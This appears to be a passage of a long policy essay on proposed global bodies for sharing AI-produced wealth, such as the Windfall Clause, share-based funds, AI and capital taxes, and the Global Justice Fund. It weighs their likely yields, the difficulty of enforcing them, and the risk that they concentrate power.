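# Global institutions for distributing AI-produced wealth: whether they could work and how they could concentrate power

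## What a global body for sharing AI wealth would do, and why some want one

A global body for sharing AI wealth would collect part of the income from artificial intelligence and distribute it across national borders as money, goods or access to AI systems. No such body exists, but researchers and United Nations officials have proposed several, under names such as global dividend, global fund and global sovereign wealth fund. The term "distributing body" here covers all of them. They are a form of benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or part of the proceeds.

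The more ambitious proposals respond to a forecast that AI-produced abundance would arrive together with a fall in what people can earn by working. Abundance here means a large rise in the output of goods and services, at low cost, because AI does most of the work.

### The economic scenario

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, founding researcher Anna Yelizarova describes how AI could shrink it. In her scenario, AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks that employers now pay people to do, including projects that last weeks. Employers buy AI wherever it costs less than paying a worker. Output rises, pay stops rising with it, and the difference goes to AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and the large companies that automate fastest. Yelizarova offers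 this as something to plan for, not as a forecast.

Historical evidence partly supports this. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviews that evidence. In American industries and regions that adopted more industrial robots, productivity rose while the workers' share of income shrank. By another estimate, more than half of the change in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 came from automation that cut some workers' wages. Yet earlier waves of automation left both workers and consumers better off in the long run. People displaced by robots can look for other work because each robot does a narrow range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all economically useful tasks that people can do, would leave displaced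 workers with far fewer alternatives.

OpenAI's charter sets a goal of building systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In a survey published in 2024 and cited by Dennis and colleagues, AI researchers' combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would beat humans at every task by 2047. AI has advanced so quickly since the survey that this date now looks late. Economists disagree about how much AI would affect growth, and bottlenecks could slow automation even after the technology is ready.

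A shift of income from wages to profits would affect governments' tax receipts. Most tax systems rely heavily on wages, as Yelizarova points out, and do badly at taxing profits, which companies can move to low-tax countries. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. It taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, and so raises 24. If AI then lifts national income to 150 while wages fall to 45, the same rates raise 29.25. That is more money, but it is only 19.5 per cent of national income, down from 24 per cent, at a time when more people need support. This government could restore the old share on its own by raising its profit tax to about 21 per cent.

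### Why proponents want a global answer

That fix works only where the government can tax the profits. In a second hypothetical country, with the same starting figures but no AI companies, firms replace workers who earned 15 with AI services from abroad that cost nearly as much. Wages fall to 45, local profits stay near 40, and tax revenue drops from 24 to 19.5. The profit on the AI services is earned in another country. A tax on buying those services would recover some of the lost revenue, but it would also make AI more expensive for local firms.

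Most countries are likely to be in the second position. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, a magazine article, reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's July 2026 figures, which give the United States 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Computing power is only a rough guide to where profits will go, but such an uneven distribution seems unlikely to produce an even spread of taxable income.

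Poor countries could also lose a route to growth. For decades companies have moved production to places where wages are low, and many governments have built their development plans on the resulting export jobs. Yelizarova argues that if machines undercut even the lowest wages, companies will have reason to bring production home. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that AI that replaces labour could erode the advantage many low- and middle-income countries have in labour-intensive work. Yelizarova does not estimate how many jobs are at risk. For the overall divide, she relies on a projection by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion of it reaching the Global South outside China. PwC made that projection before today's AI systems existed, so it is more useful as an illustration of the worry than as an estimate of the divide.

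National schemes do not address this problem. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large American companies give shares to a public fund that would pay all US citizens yearly. A garment worker in Bangladesh whose job moves to an automated factory in Ohio would get nothing from it. A single global institution is one possible answer, but Yelizarova herself also mentions tax treaties that would fund public services country by country, and public ownership of AI infrastructure.

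### The moral claim

Some argue for sharing AI wealth on the basis of entitlement rather than need. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, even people who contributed nothing directly to them. An opportunity to benefit, they argue, is not enough. They give five arguments for this "Central Claim", based on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where a person is born, the shared "tree of knowledge" from which inventions grow, and the injustice of global economic rules.

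The human-rights argument starts from the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. People also have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education. When a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure those goods, the people who lack them have a claim to it that can override the owner's exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument has gaps. It covers only technologies on which basic needs depend, and they think AI does not yet meet that test in most of its uses. It leaves open how far the duty falls on companies as well as states. It also loses force as needs are met, so on its own it could justify payments that guarantee a minimum standard of living, but not an equal share of the wealth. They accept that no single argument settles the matter, but hold that the five together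 do so in most cases.

Yelizarova's own reasoning is closest to the tree of knowledge argument. She writes that AI companies build their systems on public data and centuries of accumulated learning, and that if they want broad exemptions from copyright law, the public could ask for a living income in exchange.

Someone could fully accept the Central Claim and still oppose a distributing body. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from a technology from any right to a say in how it is governed. They expect that sharing the benefits will require a mix of open publication of research and models, free products, state services and coordinated global action. They also see advantages in transferring technology rather than money, because foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions. One of their examples needed no institution. After Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo,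 invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every other manufacturer use the patent for free.

### Whether markets would spread the gains unaided

If AI makes goods and services cheap, and developers release open models that anyone can run, the gains may reach everyone without a global body to collect and distribute the money. Dennis and colleagues list this objection, that benefit sharing could be "redundant", first among the challenges to it. Software crosses borders more easily than machinery does. Companies also have commercial reasons to serve poor countries, which have growing populations and rising incomes. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Mobile phones are an encouraging precedent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that they improved livelihoods, education and public health in low-income countries.

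Proponents reply that low prices do not help a person with no income, and that other people can still lose if their incomes fall faster than prices. If prices fall by half and a household's income falls by 80 per cent, the household can buy 60 per cent less than before. Access is also uneven. Two billion people have no internet connection, and AI models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Yelizarova adds that the most capable systems may be priced so high that only firms can afford them.

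The reply is strong for people who live on wages from work that AI can do, but weaker for people like subsistence farmers, who have little salary to lose and would gain from free medical or farming advice. Falling prices also help the proponents' case by making a dividend cheaper to provide. Yelizarova expects that transfers much smaller than those of present welfare systems could buy a lot in a world of very cheap goods.

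### What could be shared, and on what scale

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing by stage of production. Countries or companies can share the resources used to build AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems through applications, through interfaces that let programmers connect to a model, or by releasing models openly. Or they can share the financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. Some donors want growth in poor countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some governments want allies and markets.

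The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI is a modest, mostly resource-sharing scheme. Guterres set out a design in a 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The fund would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity and buy them a minimum: some computing power, local data sets, training, models they can adapt, and help with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would enable a group of these countries to run early projects in fields such as health, education and agriculture within two to four years. All contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for big technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions.

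Money has been slow to arrive. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026) reports that in July the General Assembly president, Annalena Baerbock, said the fund would not be set up until September and that it was too early to discuss figures. The fund was still a proposal when Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The closing declaration contained no firm financial commitments and named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Participants did suggest that countries share regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's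 *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Even the full $3 billion would come to less than forty cents for each person alive. The money could pay for training officials and renting computers, but it could not replace people's wages.

Yelizarova's global dividend would take on that larger task by regularly paying every person in the world from commonly held wealth, beginning with the poorest communities. The money would be held in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a public body, whose returns can pay for dividends or services. Alaska already runs one on oil revenue and typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Companies might contribute through a Windfall Clause, an advance promise to give away a rising percentage of extremely large profits, or by handing over shares early. Handing over shares early is a form of predistribution,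 which spreads productive assets in advance instead of transferring income afterwards. The most ambitious of these proposals is the Global Justice Fund, a global tax and dividend institution that would own about a tenth of the world's capital. The World Inequality Lab, a research centre, proposed it in June 2026.

### The working parts, and the danger in them

A distributing body of any size has to do five jobs:

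- Raise revenue, which means choosing whose profits, shares or transactions to draw on, and how heavily.
- Secure compliance, so that countries and companies join, report honestly and pay, including those with the most to lose.
- Identify recipients. A body that pays individuals needs proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to one real person who has no other account.
- Deliver the benefits, and decide whether to attach conditions. Conditionality makes a payment depend on what the recipient, a person or a state, does.
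- Govern the whole: settle who takes these decisions and who can overrule or dismiss them.

Most of this list would be easy for the UN fund, because its donors would give voluntarily and its recipients would be states. A dividend for eight billion people would make every item harder, and each solution would give some power to whoever runs it.

Many people want a distributing body because they fear power concentration, a shift of political or economic control to a small group whom others can no longer check or remove. Guterres said at Bridgetown that power is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. Those who rated "power centralization" gave it on average an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and 11 per cent if governments and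 companies took practical countermeasures. But the study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is small beside the world economy, and its definition combined the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of benefits, although a distributing body might reduce the unfairness while making the concentration worse.

A global body for distributing AI wealth could concentrate power because it would need powers that people have reason to fear. To collect from the richest companies and states, it must be able to compel them or cut them off. To pay everyone, it must keep some record of who everyone is. People who live on its payments would depend on its goodwill, and a government that lived on them would resemble a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource rather than on taxes paid by its people. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people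 hold power today partly because economies and states need their labour and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes no longer threaten anyone, and the public loses a check on both the companies and the distributing body.

Schemes for spreading wealth have ended up concentrating it before. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people knew little about markets and needed cash, so they sold the vouchers cheaply to brokers, and ownership passed to a small group of oligarchs. Czechoslovakia tried something similar with better results, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a steadier economy. A global dividend could also concentrate power in the institution that runs it, and that danger grows with the share of people's income that passes through the institution.

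## Where the money would come from and how much it would raise

The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year at market exchange rates. If a global body distributed one per cent of that, or $1.2 trillion, equally among about 8.3 billion people, each would receive about $145 a year, or 40 cents a day. These figures provide a rough scale for comparing four possible sources of money: promises by AI companies, shares in those companies, taxes on AI and capital, and taxes on the very rich.

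### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract that AI companies would sign before they earned any windfall. The threshold would be a profit of about 1 per cent of world output in a single year, and the paper found no company in history that had earned so much. The other party to the contract would be a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The amount a company owes would depend on its pre-tax profit for the year, including all its subsidiaries, as a share of world output as estimated by the World Bank or a similar body.

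They offer a schedule of rates as an illustration. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its band:

- 0 per cent on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output
- 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent
- 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent
- 50 per cent on anything above 10 per cent

Suppose a company makes a profit equal to 2 per cent of world output, which today would be $2.4 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 per cent of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is about $251 billion, or about a tenth of its profit and 0.209 per cent of world output. Shared equally, this would give each person in the world about $30 a year. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion. If ten billion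 people are alive by then, each would get $49 in 2010 prices.

Eight cents a day could add up to a large budget for vaccines or schools, but it would not replace anyone's wages. One reader, commenting on a summary of the clause by Strad, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the schedule "way too mild" and thought a top rate of 50 per cent much too low. The schedule is mild because companies have to want to sign, and those that do must still be able to compete with those that do not. The 20 per cent band is only slightly below the average corporate tax rate, and the company would pay it on top of that tax.

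O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely, and some benefits are immediate. Customers and staff may think better of the company, and governments may be less inclined to seize it or tax it heavily. They also cite the low expected cost in arguing that directors of American companies could sign without breaching their duties to the company. That argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, because a board that expected the company to earn trillions would be giving away something valuable, and shareholders would have better grounds to object.

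After signing, a company might try to book its profits in a firm that the contract did not cover. The proposed remedy is to require consolidated accounts and bind every affiliate to the contract. That would stop most attempts to shift profits on paper, but not a real break-up. If the company in the example split into two independent companies, each earning 1 per cent of world output, each would owe $10.8 billion. Together they would pay $22 billion instead of $251 billion, though their shareholders would be no poorer. The same shortfall would arise without any attempt at avoidance if competition spread AI profits across many firms.

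Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because a company that spends its income on research and training new models reports less profit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signatories would spend wastefully to avoid donating, so they designed the schedule so that a signatory always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns. A company that wasted a dollar to avoid a 20-cent donation would lose 80 cents. But a fast-growing AI company would have good commercial reasons to reinvest nearly everything, and this would not be evasion. The payments might then arrive only when growth slowed, years after workers had lost their incomes.

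A court might also refuse to enforce the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues address this with clear contract terms and the 1 per cent band, which makes companies pay small sums well before a windfall. A company that had paid for several years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. This seems a reasonable answer to the legal doubt, but it does less to solve the practical problem of collecting from a company that might be richer than most governments.

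### What happened when companies were asked to pay

The Cali Fund, which governments created under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, gives some evidence on whether companies pay when nobody compels them. Companies develop drugs, cosmetics and seeds using "digital sequence information", which is genetic data that anyone can look up in online databases. The fund asks them to give part of the proceeds to conservation, with at least half going to Indigenous peoples and local communities. AI companies are in a similar position because they also build products from material that others made available.

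Under the formula in the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), a company should contribute if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue, so a company with sales of $10 billion and profits of $1 billion would pay $10 million either way. But governments wrote only that companies "should" pay, and Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports that contributions are voluntary.

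The fund opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution that November, $1,000 from the British start-up TierraViva AI. In its letter announcing the gift, TierraViva AI (2025) noted that it was too small a company for the formula to apply. Its head, Paul Oldham, had been part of the initial research, according to Devex's *The problem with zombie funds*. The fund reported that one other organisation intended to make a pledge, but about a year after the launch, Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* still listed only the one contribution. The fund had no money for its own secretariat, so staff on part-time loan from the convention ran it.

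In June 2026, eight countries and the European Union called for more cooperation with business to secure contributions to the Cali Fund (Carbon Pulse, *Group of countries seeks stronger business role in Cali Fund*, 2026). Negotiators discussed the fund again in Nairobi in August (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27 July*, 2026) to prepare for an October conference in Yerevan that could confirm or reopen the fund's terms.

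The Cali Fund's $1,000 is a very poor first result when companies are asked for only 1 per cent of profits, although the fund is young and some companies may have been waiting for the Yerevan conference before paying anything. This is worse news for the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, which would also rely on donations, than for the Windfall Clause. A company that pays into the Cali Fund takes on a cost today that its rivals can avoid, whereas a company would sign the Windfall Clause while it has nothing to pay and would then be bound by the contract.

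### Shares in AI companies and their suppliers

A global fund could also own part of the companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) calls this approach universal basic capital. Each person gets a right to part of the income from capital instead of a tax-financed cash payment. In one version the paper describes, the law would require large companies to transfer some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to the population.

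Here the transfer of shares is the payment. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller fraction of the company afterwards. The fund has to count shares, which are much harder to misreport than profits.

If the fund held 10 per cent of the company that earns 2 per cent of world output, its part of the profits would be 0.2 per cent of world output, or $29 a person before corporate tax. The Windfall Clause would raise almost the same amount from that company. Unlike the Windfall Clause payment, the fund's income would not fall if the company were split in two, since the fund would own a tenth of each half. Reinvestment would delay the cash but should make the fund's shares more valuable. The other owners could still cheat the fund by issuing new shares to themselves, or by moving the best parts of the business into another company they control. All minority shareholders face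 these risks, and company law gives some protection where the courts are reliable.

Shares in AI companies are cheapest before anyone knows whether AI will be profitable. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion costs $100 billion, or $12 for each person in the world. If the company later made annual profits equal to 2 per cent of world output and investors valued it at twenty times its profits, the same tenth would cost $4.8 trillion. Growiec and colleagues report the economists Korinek and Lockwood's argument that wide ownership of AI shares also insures people against uncertainty about how AI will develop. Shareholders gain if AI companies come to dominate the economy, and if AI disappoints and the shares are worth little, most people still have their wages.

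Growiec and colleagues add that the reduction in inequality would collapse if people could sell or accumulate their holdings. Russia's voucher scheme shows how that can happen. A single fund that holds the shares for everyone avoids the problem, but its managers would vote those shares on behalf of the whole world.

How much the fund earns would also depend on which companies it owns. In an economic model by Growiec and colleagues, most of the income from AI could end up with the owners of hardware, so a fund that owned only the developers of the leading AI models might miss most of it.

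### Taxes on AI use, computing power and capital income

Their model describes an economy with three inputs: physical capital (K), which includes factories, robots and the chips that run AI; human thinking (H); and AI software (AI). Output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where G combines human and artificial thinking into a single cognitive input and F combines that input with physical capital. The cognitive input supplies the instructions that machines carry out, so having much more of either machines or instructions does not make up for a shortage of the other. The relation between H and AI changes over time. AI needs people to use it while it is a tool, but it can replace them once it can do every essential task.

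In the model, income flows over time to whichever essential input is scarcest. As long as some essential tasks require people, human work remains scarce and workers keep a stable share of income. When AI can do everything, their share falls towards zero. AI software's share does too, because its owners can copy it onto any available hardware. Hardware takes time and materials to build, so physical capital's share rises towards 100 per cent.

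This matters for a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. In the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital, because ownership of AI software is so concentrated. In the long run it does almost nothing, because it taxes an input whose share of income is disappearing. A tax on capital, including chips and robots, continues to reduce inequality. With full automation, if the tax funds equal payments to everyone, the spread of incomes is proportional to 1 − τ, where τ is the tax rate. A 50 per cent tax would therefore halve the gap between any two people's incomes. The tax itself narrows the gap, because the equal payment adds the same amount to both incomes.

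The model's long-run outcome may be far off. Growiec and colleagues say that the share of income going to AI software could rise sharply for a time before hardware becomes the constraint. They also do not specify a market structure, assuming only that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with the only AI model of its kind could charge far more than that for years, and a tax on AI sales would then be worth having. The paper estimates effects on inequality but gives no revenue figures.

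If customers worldwide spent $1 trillion a year on AI services, a 10 per cent tax on those sales would raise $100 billion, or $12 a person. Capital income is a much larger base. Figures in the Global Justice Project's *How to Get There*, a chapter of the plan for the Global Justice Fund, imply that it is about 28 per cent of world GDP after depreciation. An extra 5 per cent tax on it would raise about 1.4 per cent of world GDP, or $200 a person. This base includes income from housing and every kind of business, so many people who have nothing to do with AI would also pay the tax.

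Each tax has its own weak point:

- **AI use:** the seller or user pays when a model runs. A seller could reduce the bill by charging little for the AI and more for something sold with it, and a user could run an open model on private machines.
- **Computing power:** the owner pays for each chip or robot. Large data centres are hard to hide, but companies can build them in countries that do not charge the tax.
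- **Capital income:** the owner pays when profits, interest or rent arrive. Growiec and colleagues expect multinational companies to avoid the tax through tax havens unless governments cooperate.

One variant, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would collect the money earlier. States would cap the total number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permit charge is harder to evade because a company has to pay it before building anything. Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as a capital tax combined with a basic income.

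Governments could also tax electricity, which meters already measure, or land, which nobody can move abroad. But natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so these taxes start from a small base. A tax on consumption could raise more during the transition, although the poor usually pay a larger share of their income in such taxes than the rich do. It would also not cover what AI-run companies spend on more machines instead of on goods for people.

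### The Global Justice Fund

The Global Justice Project's *The Global Justice Report* proposes a Global Justice Fund that would tax people according to their wealth and income, whatever industry the money came from. Its two global taxes would come on top of national ones, and each would fall on around 1 per cent of the world's population.

The wealth tax covers housing, businesses and financial assets, minus debts, with no exemptions. The rate starts from zero at €1.1 million per adult, ten times the world average, and rises steadily to 1 per cent of total wealth at €2.2 million, 5 per cent at €11 million, 10 per cent at €55 million and 20 per cent at €550 million and above. A person with €1 billion would owe €200 million in the first year. Without new income, that fortune would halve in about three years.

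The income tax applies to what people have left after national taxes. The rate rises from zero at €149,100 a year to 20 per cent at €426,000, 50 per cent at about €2.2 million and 90 per cent at €110 million.

In the first decade the fund would save most of the money. It would put 8.4 per cent of world GDP a year into a World Sovereign Fund, whose assets would reach about 60 per cent of world GDP by 2035. That is some forty times the size of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The income from these investments would then gradually replace the taxes. The Global Justice Project projects the following yearly revenue, as a share of world GDP:

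| Period | Wealth tax | Income tax | Investment income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2035 | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2036–2060 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 2060–2100 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.8% |

These sums are far larger than official development aid, which is less than 0.3 per cent of world GDP, according to *The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the plan. Billionaires could not supply the money alone. In 2026 they would pay 4.2 per cent of world GDP in wealth tax, while less wealthy millionaires would pay 6.1 per cent. The billionaires' payments would then shrink quickly as they gave up their assets.

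The fund could also give away less than its projected investment income. The projections don't subtract the cost of replacing worn-out capital, so after 2060 about half of the fund's revenue would go back into investments. The fund would borrow the equivalent of 30 per cent of world GDP to buy more assets, and about a sixth of its investment income would depend on that debt.

Governments would receive the payments in proportion to population, for climate investment, health and education, so households would not necessarily get any cash. The payments would peak around 2030 to 2040 at about €1,900 per person a year, in euros adjusted for price differences between countries. Of this, €850 would be for climate investment, €630 for health and €420 for education. A country of 50 million people would then receive about €95 billion a year.

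The plan is about climate change and inequality, and neither the report's summary nor its chapter on the fund mentions AI. Its economic assumptions differ sharply from those of people who expect AI-produced abundance. Growth per person in the richest regions would be between 0 and 0.5 per cent a year, and capital's share of world GDP, before depreciation, would fall from 46 per cent in 2025 to 36 per cent by 2100.

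A fund that owns a tenth of the world's capital gets about a tenth of the income from it, which is 4.6 per cent of world GDP at today's capital share and 3.6 per cent at the share projected for 2100. If AI instead raised capital's share to 80 per cent, the fund would earn 8 per cent of a larger GDP, before paying to replace worn-out capital. The fund's design may therefore suit an AI economy better than the one it was designed for, provided the fund already owned its tenth before the change came.

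### Whether owners could value and pay the wealth tax

Richard Murphy, an accountant who helped found the Tax Justice Network, argues on his blog, Tax Research UK, that the wealth tax would be unworkable. Rich people hold assets through chains of trusts and companies in several countries, which can make it hard to establish who owns what. Nobody knows the value of a painting that has not been on sale for a century. Officials would have to settle such questions every year. The tax would also lower the values it was based on, because buyers would pay less for an asset that was taxed every year.

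Murphy's main objection is that wealth is not cash. If investors value a company at twenty times its annual profit, a 20 per cent wealth tax on its owner comes to four years of profit, and no bank would lend against such a business to pay it. Selling shares each year would push prices down, and the buyers might face the tax themselves.

Some of Murphy's figures are too high. He applies a rate of 2 per cent to fortunes between $1 million and $10 million, and so calculates that the owner of a £1.5 million London house would owe £30,000 a year. Under the published schedule, a single owner with no other wealth would owe roughly 0.6 per cent, or less than £9,000, and a couple who owned the house jointly would owe nothing.

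The arithmetic for billionaires is right, however, and the Global Justice Project accepts it. The chapter says that the richest taxpayers could pay only by giving up assets. They could hand shares directly to the World Sovereign Fund, or sell them to less wealthy people who face low rates or none, such as a company's own employees. After the Second World War, France let people pay a special wealth tax in shares, which it placed in a state investment company. Germany and Japan also levied exceptional wealth taxes after the war, with top rates of 50 and 90 per cent respectively, and countries often let people pay such taxes over several years. Social Europe's *A solidarity tax on billionaires could raise €800 billion* describes a current French proposal that would also collect shares for a sovereign fund. The proposal would charge people who leave France in proportion to the years they had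 lived there.

Payment in shares largely solves the cash problem, since the fund is meant to hold shares. It also makes valuation easier for the largest fortunes. Someone who clearly has far more than €550 million owes 20 per cent, and can settle the tax on a company holding by handing over a fifth of the shares, without anyone having to value them. Payment in shares helps little with houses, art, or fortunes near a threshold, and it does not uncover hidden owners. Murphy says that taking ownership in this way is effectively nationalisation and that its supporters should call it that. The description seems fair for the largest fortunes. The chapter openly advocates a "mixed property" system with more public ownership, though it still calls the instrument a tax.

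In the Daily Herald's *A villainous blueprint for managed poverty*, the economist Veronique de Rugy argues that the plan is inconsistent because it relies on a vast stock of wealth, much of it American, while holding growth in rich countries near zero. Share prices reflect expected profits, she argues, so the plan would destroy much of the value it would tax. She also argues that nobody could collect such sums without a coercive world authority.

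The Global Justice Project responds to the general worry about growth by pointing out that inequality fell sharply in Western and Nordic Europe during the twentieth century while productivity rose quickly. This evidence is relevant, but no country in that period faced a permanent global tax of 20 per cent a year on its largest fortunes. Its projections also assume that the world's capital stock rises from 521 per cent of GDP to 600 per cent by 2100, the opposite of what de Rugy predicts.

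A fall in asset prices would hurt the wealth tax more than the direct transfer of shares. The tax thresholds are multiples of average wealth, so if all assets lost a third of their value, most people would stay in the same bracket and receipts would fall by about a third. The tax would then raise about 4.5 per cent of world GDP a year in the first decade, instead of 6.8. The fund would still receive the same fraction of each company that handed over shares directly, and its later income would depend on those companies' profits. De Rugy's point about near-zero growth would not apply to a distributing body that taxed AI wealth without trying to limit growth.

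### The yields compared

The table puts the main examples on one scale, using today's world output and population and assuming that everyone pays in full.

| Source | Example | Share of world output | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | One company earning 2% of world output | 0.21% | $30 |
| Windfall Clause | Two companies earning 1% each | 0.02% | $3 |
| Shares | 10% of the same one or two companies | 0.20% | $29 |
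| Tax on AI use | 10% of $1 trillion in sales | 0.08% | $12 |
| Tax on capital income | An extra 5% worldwide | 1.4% | $200 |
| Global Justice Fund | Average payment to countries, 2036–2060 | 5.7% | $825 |

The proposals in the first three rows depend on a company, or a pair of companies, far more profitable than any in history. The last two draw on existing wealth, which is why they would raise so much more, but they also need governments to tax people and companies that can move their money. Only the Global Justice Fund comes near Alaska's yearly dividend of $1,000 to $2,000. Some of the revenue might still be raised if large countries stayed out, and Bothe and colleagues argue that a coalition without the United States or China could, under certain conditions, carry out the plan. For AI wealth, their absence would be a serious gap because those two countries dominate AI computing power.

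## Getting countries and companies to join, report and pay

No one can force the United States or China to join a distributing body, so each government would have to decide that the benefits of membership outweigh the burdens. Companies are easier to compel, but only by a government with power over them, and most leading AI companies are based in those two countries.

### When a leading state would join

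A government that considers only its own country's interests would join if

B + P > C + K

Here B is the yearly value of the benefits of membership, such as cooperation on AI safety. P is what the country would lose to penalties if it stayed out. C is what it pays minus what its residents get back, and K is the value it puts on the control it gives up.

Suppose the leading state has an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, and every member pays 1 per cent of its output. The state pays $300 billion. The body divides $1.2 trillion equally among the world's people, and the state's residents, who are 4 per cent of the world's population, receive about $50 billion. C is therefore about $250 billion. B and K are guesses, but if the government puts them at $80 billion and $50 billion respectively, it will join only if staying out would cost it more than about $220 billion a year.

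Trade penalties are one way to raise that cost. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which does whatever is best for its own income. Without a tariff, no region joins. In one example the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries are already members, and the United States is deciding what to do. Its yearly gains and losses, in billions of dollars at 2011 prices, are:

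| | US stays out | US joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by staying out and letting others cut their emissions. The tariff makes joining $52.3 billion more attractive, but only $15.6 billion of that comes from avoiding the tariff on its own exports. The other $36.7 billion is what the United States would gain by charging the tariff to countries still outside, and it would lose that gain if they all joined.

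The same tariff would do much less to get a state to join a distributing body. The $15.6 billion penalty was about 0.1 per cent of American output in 2011, equivalent to $30 billion in the $30 trillion economy. The gain from charging outsiders would add about $70 billion on the same scale. The total is less than half of the $220 billion required. If members paid only 0.3 per cent of output, however, the state's net payment would fall to $75 billion and it would need only $45 billion of outside pressure to join. Each person in the world would then receive about $43 a year.

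Nordhaus's own results follow this pattern. When the carbon price is $25 a ton, a tariff of around 2 per cent is enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff isn't enough to bring them all in, because cutting emissions is so expensive that many would rather pay the tariff.

His assumption that outsiders will not retaliate is doubtful for AI. He proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that leads in AI could respond with tariffs or by cutting off access to its models. Losing access might hurt more than tariffs if other countries' hospitals and banks relied on those models.

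He also assumes that members do not pay one another, because payments make coalitions unstable. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating, decide by majority how to divide them, and start with 100 each. Two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of those two more than 110, and a majority can overturn any division in this way. A distributing body exists to make payments, so it cannot avoid this problem by banning them. A fixed formula, such as an equal amount for every person, would leave less to bargain over, as long as a simple majority could not rewrite it.

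Nordhaus warned that such tariffs endanger the world trading system and should not be used for "every worthy initiative". Countries could impose a narrower penalty by withholding supplies that AI companies need, such as chips. The supply chain for AI chips runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States needed cooperation from these governments for its controls on chip exports to China. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan for a jointly owned AI project also involves excluding outsiders from trade. But suppliers that cut off American companies would lose some of their best customers, and several of these governments rely on the United States for their defence.

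### Why a leading state might agree, and later stop paying

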